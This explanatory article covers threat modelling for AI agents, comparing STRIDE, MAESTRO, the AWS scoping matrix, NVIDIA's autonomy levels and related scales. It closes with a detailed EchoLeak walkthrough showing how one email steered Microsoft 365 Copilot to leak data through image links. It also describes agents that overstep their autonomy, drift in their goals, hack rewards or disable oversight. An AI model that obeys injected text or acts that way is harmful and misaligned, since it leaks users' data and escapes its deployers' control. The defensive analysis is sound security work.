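# Threat modelling for AI agents: from prompt manipulation to goal misalignment and unintended autonomy

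## What a threat model is and what an AI agent changes

Threat modelling is the practice, originally from software security, of working out what could go wrong with a system and what to do about it, preferably before the system goes into use. A threat model is a structured account of what people want to protect, what could harm it and by what route, and how likely and how bad that harm would be. Companies now apply the practice to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools. Its output triggers actions, such as running a command, sending an email or deleting a file, and it reads the results before acting again.

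An AI agent can cause harm because an outsider manipulates it. It may also do so with no outsider involved, because it misreads its task or acts with more independence than anyone meant to give it. Security engineers designed most of the established threat modelling methods with outsiders in mind, and much of the current work on agents examines how far those methods still apply.

### The four questions

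Most modern threat modelling follows four questions: what a team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good job. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains that the loose wording is deliberate. People who disagree about the definition of a threat can usually still say what might go wrong.

Teams tend to answer the opening question with a diagram of how data moves through the system. *Threat Modeling* (Meier, Mackman and colleagues, 2003), a chapter of Microsoft's guide to securing web applications, gives the standard vocabulary for reading such a diagram. An asset is anything of value, and a vulnerability is a weakness that makes harm to an asset possible. In the chapter's analogy, the jewellery in a house is the asset, a burglar is the attacker (or adversary), an open door is the vulnerability,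 and closing and locking the door is the countermeasure. An entry point is any place where input gets in, such as a web form. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. The receiving code should assume that anything crossing the boundary is malicious, and check it.

Suppose a small firm wants an assistant that reads the office inbox, looks up customers in a database and drafts replies. The assets include the customer records and the firm's reputation. The inbox is an entry point that anyone can write to. A trust boundary separates strangers' emails from the assistant, which can open the database.

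After listing what can go wrong, a team has to judge the consequences. Meier and colleagues weigh the probability of each threat against the damage, and accept that some threats cost less to live with than to fix. This calculation is misleading for AI systems with very many users, according to Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, because a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day. Microsoft advises teams to prioritise threats by severity and use likelihood to shape the response, with human review for rare disasters and automatic controls for frequent failures. Shostack lists the usual risk management options for dealing with a threat, which are to reduce it, remove it, accept it or transfer it to someone else.

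Many teams use a checklist to find threats. The best known is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced in a 1999 Microsoft memo, *The Threats To Our Products*. The name is an acronym of six threat categories. In a post about training Microsoft's developers to use the list, Shostack pairs each category with the security property it violates and gives examples like these.

| Category | Property violated | Example |
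|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Pretending to be microsoft.com |
| Tampering | Integrity | Altering data as it crosses a local network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Falsely denying having sent an email |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Publishing a customer list on a website |
| Denial of service | Availability | Crashing a website |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An ordinary user gaining an administrator's powers |

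### The agent loop

A simple chatbot receives text and returns text. An attacker who corrupts one exchange with it corrupts only that exchange, according to *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a November 2025 framework from Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). An agent keeps working after a single exchange, so the corruption can affect what it does next.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working folder and finally the user's request, such as adding an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a finished answer or a request to use a tool, for instance a command that prints the README. If the model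 requests a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats, potentially hundreds of times, until the model returns a message for the user with no tool call in it. Anthropic reserves the word "agent" for systems like this, in which the model directs its own process, and calls a system that follows a predefined path a workflow.

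The agent loop adds four things that a bare chatbot lacks. With tools, the model's bad output can lead directly to a harmful action. Memory lets a mistake or a planted falsehood persist into later sessions. Credentials, the passwords and keys an agent needs to open a mailbox or a database, make other systems treat its requests as authorised. And when agents work together, a fault in one can spread to the others through ordinary messages.

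Limits on the agent may also cover less than a user expects. Codex has a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to restrict what a program can reach, but Bolin notes that it applies only to the command tool that Codex supplies. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. A threat modeller would therefore draw a trust boundary between the command tool and the tools from outside servers.

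### Instructions and data in one stream

Once the harness appends the README to the prompt, the file's contents are in the same text as the user's request. If somebody has written a command into that file, the model may follow it. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection.

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the form's contents separate from the command so that the database engine cannot execute those contents. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece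 of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation separates instructions from data.

Developers do label the parts of a prompt. Codex, for example, gives each item a role that shows how much weight it should carry, with the system's instructions ranked above the user's. Training can make a model respect such rankings more often. But in David C's view, all these measures impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not make, so they make attacks less likely to work but still possible. *Agentic AI Security*, a survey by Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), reports that attackers who adapted their text to the defences achieved a 50% success rate against eight of them.

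In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker, as when a customer tells a support chatbot to ignore its rules and reveal internal data. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker supplies content that the model reads later. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve them for interview. The recruiter has done nothing wrong and may never see the line. Goal hijacking occurs when injected text replaces an agent's objective, so that its later steps serve the attacker too.

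Long before language models, security engineers used the term "confused deputy" for a program tricked into using its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy recalled a compiler (a program that translates code) on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in its own system folder, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user supplied the name of the billing file, which was in that folder. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost. The user had no right to touch the file, but the compiler did, and it could not separate its own authority from the user's.

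Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a separate permission for each file, so that users no longer gained the compiler's powers by naming a file. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", and so recommends limiting what it can do. One rule in the post, taken from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, the inbox assistant would have no access to the customer database while reading a stranger's email, because the stranger has none. The rule is sound, but it prevents the assistant from doing much of what the firm wanted it for.

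### Agency, autonomy and going wrong without an attacker

How much damage a confused agent can do depends on its agency and its autonomy, which people often don't distinguish in everyday speech. Agency is the range of actions a system has the permissions and tools to take. Autonomy is how far it decides and acts without a person's approval. A house-sitter who has keys to every room but must phone the owner before moving anything has much agency and little autonomy. A robot lawnmower has little agency and much autonomy, since it can only mow but does so without anyone's approval. AWS defines four levels, called scopes, based on agency and autonomy, and uses permission limits to control agency and human oversight to control autonomy.

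Goal misalignment occurs when an agent pursues a goal, or follows an interpretation of its task, that the people it works for would reject and that no attacker introduced. For example, an assistant asked to clear an inbox might delete four hundred unread messages, which meets the literal request but not the user's intent. An agent can also pursue an acceptable goal by unacceptable means. Josh Beck, a security architect at the software company SAS, gives the example of a person who reaches a restaurant by running down the street screaming, which works but is not what anyone had in mind. Reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a task by a route its designer did not intend, is a related problem. An agent can do all of this without wanting anything in the human sense.

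The condition about the attacker matters, and usage varies. Beck holds that instructions planted in a tool's description are not a case of misalignment, because the agent is still trying to carry out its proper goal with what it has, and whoever planted the instructions caused the behaviour. Chhabra and colleagues extend the word "injection" to cases with no adversary, such as a badly worded request that happens to override the system's rules. Misalignment seems the better label for those cases, since nobody planted anything.

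Unintended autonomy means that an agent acts with more independence or reach than its deployer intended, whatever its goal. Suppose the firm wanted the assistant to draft letters for a person to approve, but its mail account also had permission to send and nobody set up the approval step. If the assistant writes a letter to a customer and sends it, that is unintended autonomy, even if the letter is word for word what the owner would have written. Microsoft, writing about risks in agentic applications, says a system can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a human would be unlikely to approve, because its boundaries were unclear or its permissions too broad.

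These examples show that the two faults can occur separately. The assistant that emptied the inbox may have had its owner's full permission to delete mail unasked, in which case it misread the job but stayed within the independence it had been given. The assistant that sent the letter read the job correctly but exceeded its independence. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* (2026) makes a similar distinction, defining excessive agency, goal drift and reward hacking separately. The distinction matters in practice because the faults need different repairs. Removing the permission to send mail would have stopped the letter but not the deletion of the four hundred messages. One agent can have both faults, and a misread task does more harm when nobody has to approve the result.

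### The missing adversary

Classic threat modelling has trouble with both faults because in practice it assumes that harm starts with an adversary and that components otherwise behave as designed. Meier and colleagues do define a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that might damage an asset, and the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement of principles by fifteen practitioners, warns against exaggerated attention to adversaries. But the working instructions focus on attackers. Meier and colleagues tell teams to apply STRIDE by considering an attacker's goals. OWASP, an online community devoted to software security, describes entry points as places where a potential attacker could interact with an application, and assets as things an attacker would be interested in. A team that follows these steps will have a good list of attackers but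 may never ask whether a trusted component could cause harm itself.

Assuming that a system is safe because each component behaves as intended causes trouble even when there is an attacker. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider (2026) imagines a reviewer who applies STRIDE to an office assistant one component at a time. Every component passes because the mailbox requires authentication, the retrieval system filters documents, and the tools are on an approved list. Yet without any component failing, a hostile email can influence what the assistant retrieves, which changes its plan and leads to a permitted tool call that sends data out. Schneider proposes analysing the whole path instead of the parts, and STRIDE's own categories are enough for that analysis.

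*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offers a wider critique covering six existing methods. Huang considers STRIDE a sound starting point, but says it omits attacks on machine learning itself, such as data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from), and has difficulty representing autonomous behaviour or interactions between agents. PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, takes a team through seven stages, from business objectives to attack modelling and an analysis of impact. Huang credits it with close attention to attackers' motives, but finds it laborious and says it needs extending to cover manipulated goals and the unintended consequences of autonomy. The gaps Huang finds across the existing methods include unpredictable agents and goal misalignment.

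The criticism of STRIDE is partly fair. An agent that wipes a database by mistake has still violated integrity and availability, so the damage fits STRIDE's six categories. But nothing in those categories directs an analyst to look for an agent's mistake as the cause.

Huang's replacement is MAESTRO, short for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. It divides an agent system into seven layers:

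1. foundation models
2. data operations
3. agent frameworks
4. deployment and infrastructure
5. evaluation and observability
6. security and compliance
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and other agents

An analyst works through a list of threats for each layer, then looks for threats that cross between layers, rates them all by likelihood and impact, and plans countermeasures. The cross-layer step is the most useful addition. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure at layer 4 and uses that access to plant false data at layer 2, which corrupts the next update of the model at layer 1. MAESTRO also includes the "goal misalignment cascade", in which one agent's wrong goal spreads to others.

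Huang only partly covers misalignment itself, though. The illustration is a stock-trading agent that maximises losses after somebody has corrupted it, and the example cascade begins with poisoned data. For a single agent, the listed threat is an attacker who changes its goal. There are exceptions, such as agents that compete for resources and cause harm inadvertently, but most of the cases involve an attacker and so count as goal hijacking or sabotage by the definition above.

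Beck's extension of MAESTRO at SAS partly addresses goal misalignment. In one scenario, a user has two agents, one for writing code and one for email and the calendar. Although nobody is malicious, the coding agent drifts towards producing nothing but video games and persuades the other agent to schedule gaming activities for the user. Beck proposes marking every place on the system diagram where agents exchange goals, much as engineers already mark trust boundaries, and checking what passes there. This would help with goals that spread between agents, but less with a lone agent that misreads its own instructions, because there is no exchange to check.

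Government bodies have also begun to list that case as a security problem. In January 2026, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, asked the public for information on securing agents. Its request covered hostile input and poisoned models, as well as models that harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

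## The AWS scale of four levels of autonomy

The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix from AWS places every agent in one of four scopes. The lowest scope covers assistants that only read and report when a person asks, and the highest covers agents that start their own work. AWS illustrates every scope with the same example, an assistant that arranges meetings.

### One calendar assistant at four scopes

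At Scope 1, which AWS labels "no agency", a user asks for a time to meet a colleague. The assistant searches both calendars and suggests times. It reaches the calendars through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. The assistant cannot change anything, so the user has to create the meeting. AWS expects agents at this scope to follow steps that people set in advance, with no planning of their own.

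At Scope 2 ("prescribed agency"), the assistant also offers to send the invitation, then waits for the user to check the proposed time and agree. An agent at this scope can search and analyse without permission and ask the user to clarify ambiguities, but a person must approve any consequential action.

At Scope 3 ("supervised agency"), the user still makes the request, but the assistant books the best slot without asking the user to confirm. It adds the meeting to everybody's calendar on the user's authority.

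At Scope 4 ("full agency"), the calendar assistant acts without anyone asking it to. It reads in another agent's summary of a video meeting that six people agreed to a whiteboard session on Friday, then finds and books a time when all six are free.

At Scope 4, the assistant has the same power over a calendar as at Scope 3, but it now also decides whether anyone wants a meeting. If somebody suggested the whiteboard session as a joke and the summary didn't reflect that, the assistant would still book it for six people. At Scope 2, a user would probably have caught the mistake.

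The Scope 4 example also leaves unclear whose authority the assistant should use. AWS has the assistant book with the identity of "the user who is asking for the meeting", but in this version no user asks. The assistant has to infer that person from the summary, and if the summary credits the idea to the wrong person, the assistant would act in the wrong person's name. AWS has since announced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). That could at least help a calendar system record which agent made the booking.

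### What each scope adds

AWS names the main security challenges at each scope. The table sets them beside the matching version of the calendar assistant.

| Scope | Calendar assistant | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Finds free times | Prompt injection that breaks the fixed workflow; corrupted data passing between steps; leaks between separate runs |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Proposes a time and waits for approval | Ways round the approval step; extra privileges for the agent; approval that no longer works as a check |
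| 3. Supervised agency | Books when asked | Scope creep; loss of control during a run; actions that nobody can explain or audit |
| 4. Full agency | Books unasked after reading meeting notes | Capability drift; an agent that disables oversight; departure from the organisation's aims |

Scope creep here means that the agent's task grows beyond the original request, not that the agent moves up the four scopes. For example, a Scope 3 assistant asked to find an hour with a colleague might cancel two other meetings to make room. Capability drift means that the agent becomes able to do more, as when a calendar assistant connects itself to a travel-booking service that nobody approved. AWS lists capability expansion both as a feature of Scope 4 agents and, when unauthorised, as a threat at that scope.

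Most of the threats at Scopes 1 and 2 involve an attacker or a weak approval step. Threats at Scopes 3 and 4 can start with the agent itself, as an assistant could cancel those two meetings without anyone tricking it. AWS does not sort its list by origin, and outsiders still appear at Scope 4, where they may tamper with the channel people use to interrupt the agent. But an analyst who looked only for attackers would miss much more at Scope 4 than at Scope 1.

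Threats also accumulate up the scale. Suppose an outsider sends the user a meeting invitation with instructions to the assistant hidden in its title. At Scope 1 the injected text can distort the times the assistant suggests. At Scope 2 it can add the attacker's address to the guest list of a proposed meeting, and the user may approve the proposal without reading the list. At Scope 3 the assistant sends the invitation to those guests without the user checking it. At Scope 4 the attacker does not have to wait for the user to ask for a meeting, because the assistant is already watching for material to act on.

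So prompt injection, which AWS puts first at Scope 1, can do its worst damage at Scope 4. The "dominant" threat at a scope is the one that the scope adds, which may not be the most harmful one there. *Agentic security*, a 2026 AWS post about a later set of stages, states explicitly that each stage inherits all the security requirements of the stages before it. The matrix has a small exception at Scope 3, where the agent has no compulsory approval step, so attacks on the channel for interrupting the agent replace attacks on that step.

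AWS pairs each scope with controls in six areas, including identity, logging and the boundaries on what an agent may do. Logging starts with simple activity records at Scope 1 and adds human approvals at Scope 2. It extends to the agent's actions and reasoning at Scope 3, and to continuous analysis of its behaviour at Scope 4. Boundaries go from hard-coded limits at Scope 1 to "self-adjusting boundaries" at Scope 4. This seems an odd choice, because such boundaries could drift along with the agent they are supposed to contain.

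AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* (2026) is stricter and advises organisations to begin with fixed controls outside the agent, because a model cannot reliably enforce the limits developers tell it to respect. Some limits should probably be permanent, although AWS accepts that specialised agents might eventually replace some of the fixed controls.

At the higher scopes, people approve fewer individual actions and do more auditing, testing and design of controls. The 2026 principles recommend that organisations extend autonomy one type of operation at a time. The organisation records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened, then relaxes approval where the record is good and restores it if the record gets worse. The calendar assistant might book internal meetings without approval but still need permission to invite outsiders. AWS also warns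 that people who must approve everything may start approving by reflex, which would leave a Scope 2 agent with roughly the oversight of a Scope 3 agent.

### Two dimensions on one scale

Within a month of the matrix's release, Ken Huang, who devised the MAESTRO framework, criticised it in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (2025). Huang objects first to the label "no agency" for Scope 1, because a read-only agent still writes its own queries, chooses which sources to open and judges what is relevant. Those choices can expose information. An agent might combine harmless records into something confidential, or an intruder might use its queries to map a company's data before an attack. Huang would rename the scope "Read-Only Limited Agency".

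The objection holds even under AWS's own definition of agency, since reading a calendar is an action the assistant has permission to take. AWS can partly answer it, because a Scope 1 agent should follow fixed steps that leave it few choices. But a fixed workflow can still give the same model both private data and a stranger's text. The EchoLeak flaw of 2025 allowed data theft through an assistant that could only read.

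In May 2026, AWS introduced a simpler classification that deals better with AI reading data. It divides systems into AI that answers questions, AI that connects to a company's data, and AI that acts. AWS treats every query by the second kind as a request for access to that data, which is close to Huang's point. But Scopes 2, 3 and 4 all fall under "acts", so the newer classification hardly distinguishes degrees of autonomy.

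Huang's second, more serious objection is that the four scopes raise agency and autonomy together, from none to limited to high to full, although AWS treats the two as separate. If each dimension has four levels, there are sixteen possible combinations, and the matrix covers only the four in which both levels are the same.

Huang's example of an agent off the diagonal is a fraud monitor that scans millions of payments a day. It decides what to investigate, but it can only raise alerts for people to review, not block payments or change accounts. It resembles a Scope 1 agent because it has no write access, but it also resembles a Scope 4 agent because it starts its own work. The robot lawnmower, with little agency and much autonomy, has no obvious place on the scale either.

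### A grid and a score

Huang replaces the single scale with a three-by-three grid. The rows show whether an agent can only read data, only write it, or do both. The columns show low, medium and high autonomy. At low autonomy, a person approves most or all decisions. At medium, a person approves only high-risk operations, and at high, people review actions afterwards. Huang labels the columns "agency level", but they measure what AWS calls autonomy. Rows and columns are each ranked from 1 to 3, and the risk score is the product of the two ranks.

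| | Low autonomy (1) | Medium autonomy (2) | High autonomy (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Write only (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Read and write (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 |

A score of 1 or 2 is acceptable for most uses with standard controls. A score of 3 or 4 requires enhanced monitoring and a mature security programme. A score of 6 requires approval from the organisation's leadership, and a score of 9 requires continuous validation and another AI system to watch the agent.

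The grid is useful for planning. In Huang's sample schedule, an agent only reads for its first year, while its autonomy rises from low to high. When it gains write access, its autonomy drops back to medium for six months, a sensible precaution that the AWS scale cannot represent. The write-only row is less convincing, because Huang's example, an agent that manages computer configurations, reads configuration files and performance data before it changes anything. In practice, "write only" seems to mean that the agent reads nothing sensitive.

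A bigger problem is that the score contradicts Huang's own assessment of risk. The fraud monitor only reads (1) and has high autonomy (3), so it scores 1 × 3 = 3. An agent that writes (2) but needs approval for every change (1) scores 2 × 1 = 2. The monitor is therefore rated riskier and falls in a band with stricter requirements. But Huang calls the monitor "inherently lower risk despite high autonomy", reasoning that a compromised writing agent could carry out a malicious change that a person had approved.

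The contradiction arises because the score treats ranks as quantities. The ranks 1, 2 and 3 order the rows by risk but don't show how far apart they are, and multiplication depends on those distances. Let r and w be the weights for reading and writing, and l and h the weights for low and high autonomy. The monitor outscores the writing agent when r × h > w × l, or equivalently when h/l > w/r. With Huang's numbers, h/l is 3 and w/r is 2. These numbers build in the assumption that going from low to high autonomy triples the risk, while going from reading to writing only doubles it.

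Huang offers no evidence for those ratios, and other weights fit the ranking just as well. Weights of 1, 4 and 5, for example, would keep the rows in the same order as 1, 2 and 3. The monitor would still score 3, but the writing agent would score 4, which agrees with Huang's text.

An agent that is higher on one axis and at least as high on the other gets the higher score under any weights that rise with the ranks. This holds for 27 of the 36 pairs that the nine cells form. In the other nine, one agent has riskier data operations and the other has more autonomy, so the result depends on the weights. Huang added the second axis to capture these cases, but the score is least reliable for them.

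Huang calls this a risk score and recommends using it, together with business importance, to decide which agents to fix first. If the two agents mattered equally to the business, a company that followed this advice would start with the monitor, which Huang considers safer. The score could be read more charitably as a measure of how much automated supervision an agent needs, since a monitor that runs day and night may well need more than an agent whose every change a person reviews. When setting priorities, a company would do better to keep the two ranks separate and discuss the trade-off directly.

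### Scales that measure something else

Security researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA define autonomy by how hard it is to predict the route that data takes through a system. Lynch and Harang (2025), in *From Prompts to Pwns*, presented NVIDIA's tiers at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, and NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* explains them in more detail:

- **Level 0:** one request leads to one call to one model.
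- **Level 1:** one request leads to several calls in a fixed order.
- **Level 2:** the model chooses between branches at fixed points, so a designer can still list every possible route.
- **Level 3:** the model freely decides which tools to use and when to stop, and it can loop back and revise its plan.

The loop at Level 3 greatly increases the number of possible routes through the system. A Level 2 system with three two-way choices has at most eight routes. A Level 3 agent that picks one of five tools at each of ten steps has 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. Nobody can check each of these for a point where a stranger's text reaches a sensitive tool.

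NVIDIA suggests taint tracing for such agents. The system marks any run that has taken in untrusted data, then either blocks sensitive tools or requires a person to authorise them again. Designers of Level 1 and Level 2 systems can see in advance how far the taint will spread. At Level 3, it can spread through the loop to almost every later step, so taint tracing becomes close to unworkable in the general case. NVIDIA's fallback is manual approval for every sensitive tool, which amounts to moving the agent down to Scope 2.

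The NVIDIA and AWS scales can rank the same two assistants in opposite orders. A Scope 2 calendar assistant that plans its own searches freely but needs approval to book belongs at NVIDIA's Level 3, since approval is a safeguard and does not change the level. Now suppose a Scope 4 assistant always reads the summary, decides whether it mentions a meeting, finds a slot and books it. It would be at about Level 2, because its routes are few and known. NVIDIA has no separate level for agents that start their own work, and all its definitions begin with a user's request.

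AWS and NVIDIA also disagree about how autonomy affects risk. The *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, AWS's short reference page on the scale, describes Scope 4 as the riskiest. NVIDIA holds that greater autonomy makes a system less predictable but not necessarily riskier, and that most of the risk comes from tools that can do something sensitive, such as making a purchase or moving a robot. Without such tools, the main danger from a manipulated model is misinformation.

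NVIDIA's view supports Huang's judgement of the fraud monitor, but that support depends on what counts as a tool. NVIDIA gives the example of a plugin that displays formatted text, which an attacker can use to extract data, and Lynch and Harang warn developers that they probably have more tools than they think. NVIDIA's analysis also deals almost entirely with untrusted data. If a Level 3 agent misreads a clean instruction and deletes the wrong files, taint tracing won't catch the error because no untrusted data was involved.

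In 2026 AWS and the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, produced guidance that sets out four stages, from basic chat agents to groups of agents that delegate work to one another. According to *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, a September 2026 Help Net Security article on the guidance, prompt injection already matters at the simplest stage, before an agent has any tools or autonomy. Risk concentrates, according to the guidance, when a single agent can access sensitive data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally.

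The calendar assistant shows how this test differs from a scale of autonomy. At Scope 1 it reads private calendars and can encounter invitations from strangers, so it has the first two capabilities. It gains the third at Scope 2, when it can send invitations to outside addresses. By this test, the biggest step is from Scope 1 to Scope 2, where the user's approval becomes the main safeguard against a leak.

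The guidance's most important control is to allow only the tool calls that a rule expressly permits. This helps against both injected instructions and the model's own misbehaviour, because the rules apply to a call whatever caused it. This control cannot stop a harmful call that the rules permit.

The most ambitious of these scales, in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025), adapts a Google DeepMind classification into five levels. Level 1 is a scripted chatbot. Level 2 covers voice assistants such as Siri, where prompt injection becomes a concern. Level 3 agents plan and use tools, Level 4 agents revise their own strategies after failures, and Level 5 is an imagined lifelong assistant like Samantha in the film *Her*. The survey links each new capability to the risks it brings and the level where they first appear.

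| New capability | Risks it brings | First level |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | Planted falsehoods that persist; gradual change in values | 3 |
| Planning in several steps | Unstable plans; reward hacking | 3 |
| Using tools | Misuse of tools; irreversible actions | 3 |
| Reflecting on and changing its own strategy | Goals that drift; deception | 4 |
| Coordinating with other agents | Collusion; failures that spread | 5 |

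Su and colleagues express the same idea mathematically with a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model of a decision-maker that must pursue a reward within limits. At each time t the agent is in a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ. It seeks to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E[Σ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dᵢ for every limit i.

R is the reward for doing the task, each Cᵢ measures an unwanted effect, such as disclosing private information, and dᵢ is the most of that effect the designers will accept. E is the expected value, and γ gives later steps less weight. For the calendar assistant, R might count successful bookings and C might count private appointments it reveals to outsiders.

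Each new capability changes part of this model. Memory enlarges the set of states, because the agent's state now includes what it has stored, true or false. Tools enlarge the set of actions. Planning and self-revision change how one state leads to the next, and when there are several agents, each one's next state depends on the others. The model also helps separate the two faults that need no attacker. An agent with the wrong R is misaligned, while an agent with the right R can still exceed a limit on its independence. The model clarifies these risks, but Su and colleagues do not estimate any of its quantities for a real agent.

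The order of the levels is also questionable. The table puts coordination between agents at Level 5, but Su and colleagues also describe Level 4 agents as coordinating with others, and AWS's calendar assistant already depends on a second agent to write the summary. The survey's other main comparison rates older AI systems, standalone language models and agents across eight points of attack. Agents are rated "high risk" on all eight, which is a reasonable contrast with a chatbot but does not help distinguish safer agents from more dangerous ones.

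### The evidence behind the scales

The scales agree that tools that can take actions add to the danger, and that an agent is harder to predict the more freely it chooses its own steps. Most of them place prompt injection at or near the lowest level, and it remains a threat at higher levels. Both AWS and Su and colleagues place threats that begin with the agent, such as drifting goals, mainly in the upper levels.

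This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because none of the scales is based on a count of incidents at each level. AWS cites its work with customers, and NVIDIA cites its early experience of securing agents in the field. Su and colleagues draw on published research, much of which covers what attacks and failures are possible rather than how often they happen. Huang relies on illustrative cases. The SANS and AWS guidance comes with statistics, and Help Net Security repeats McKinsey's figures that 80% of organisations have adopted AI and 10% govern it, but those figures are not broken down by level.

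Even a good list of incidents would not show which level is the most dangerous unless it came with a count of the agents in use at each level. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents at Scope 2, and 1% of them cause an incident in a year. It also runs 50 agents at Scope 4, and 10% of those cause one. The company would record ten incidents at Scope 2 and only five at Scope 4, although each Scope 4 agent was ten times as likely to cause an incident.

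## EchoLeak: data theft from an assistant that could only read

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. Before Microsoft fixed it in May 2025, an outsider could have used it to steal a company's confidential data by sending one email to one employee, who did not have to click on anything. Copilot could not send email itself. It only searched for material and wrote answers when somebody asked a question, which puts it at about Scope 1 on the AWS scale.

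### What one email could do

Researchers at the security start-up Aim Security spent about three months working out how Copilot operated, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). They told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, found related problems in May and then finished the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim withheld its findings until 11 June. Its chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, thought five months was very long for such a repair. He attributed the delay partly to the time Microsoft needed to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them.

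*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account of the attack. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats for relevant material and adds it to the model's prompt. If the search picked up the attacker's email, the model received the attacker's instructions together with the employee's private documents. The instructions could make Copilot put private information into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser then automatically requested the image, which sent the information to the attacker.

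"Zero-click" therefore means that the employee did not have to click a link or open the email. The attack still required the employee to ask Copilot a question that brought the email into the prompt, though Aim found ways to make this likely for many different questions.

The attacker could have obtained anything in the prompt, including the conversation so far, the emails and files Copilot had retrieved, and the names of the user and the organisation. Copilot could retrieve only what that employee had permission to read, though for a finance director that could still be a great deal.

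Nobody is known to have suffered harm. Microsoft's notice on the flaw, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists it as fully mitigated and not exploited. Aim also knew of no affected customers. This assurance depends mainly on Microsoft's own records. Outsiders can't easily check it, because the attacker could also stop Copilot from citing the email as a source, and the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

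In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public information, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call the flaw the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from an AI product in general use. That overstates the case, since the only known attackers were researchers demonstrating the problem. Willison (2025) described it as an extended version of a leak already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes the narrower and more convincing claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious page or could extract only very limited data, while EchoLeak had neither restriction.

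### Across the trust boundaries

The email crossed its first trust boundary when it arrived in the employee's inbox. Ordinary email security checks for threats such as malicious attachments, and this message contained only text. The email crossed another trust boundary when Copilot retrieved it. Microsoft had a classifier there to detect injected instructions, but it missed them.

Nothing inside the prompt separated the stranger's email from the company's documents. Aim calls the attack an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, with Copilot in the role of Hardy's compiler.

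The attacker then had to get the stolen information out. A filter was supposed to remove links to outside sites from Copilot's answer, and it missed one. The browser could load images only from a list of approved servers, which did not include the attacker's. But a Microsoft service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request, so it passed the information to the attacker's server. The service was a second confused deputy, since it used its approved status on the attacker's behalf.

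| Part of the threat model | EchoLeak |
|---|---|
| Asset | Emails, files and chats in Copilot's prompt |
| Adversary | An outsider with no account at the company |
| Entry point | An employee's inbox |
| Borrowed authority | The employee's permission to read company data |
| Exit route | An image request, relayed by an approved Microsoft service |

A reviewer who examined each component separately could have passed them all. The mailbox accepted a plain email. The search returned only material the employee was entitled to read. The model followed instructions, the browser loaded an image from an approved server, and the Microsoft service fetched an address as designed. Even the two safeguards that failed could have passed reasonable tests. The link filter removed ordinary links, and a classifier can do well on known injections but miss new ones, especially since good collections of real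 injections are scarce, according to Ravia.

EchoLeak differs from the office assistant Schneider imagined, in which every component works properly, because its classifier and link filter each missed something they were meant to catch. More thorough testing might have exposed either gap. But a reviewer who found only the gap in the browser's defences would have left an earlier version of the attack intact, in which the employee had to click a link. To see the whole danger, the reviewer had to ask whether a stranger's text could reach private data and whether anything in the resulting answer could reach the stranger.

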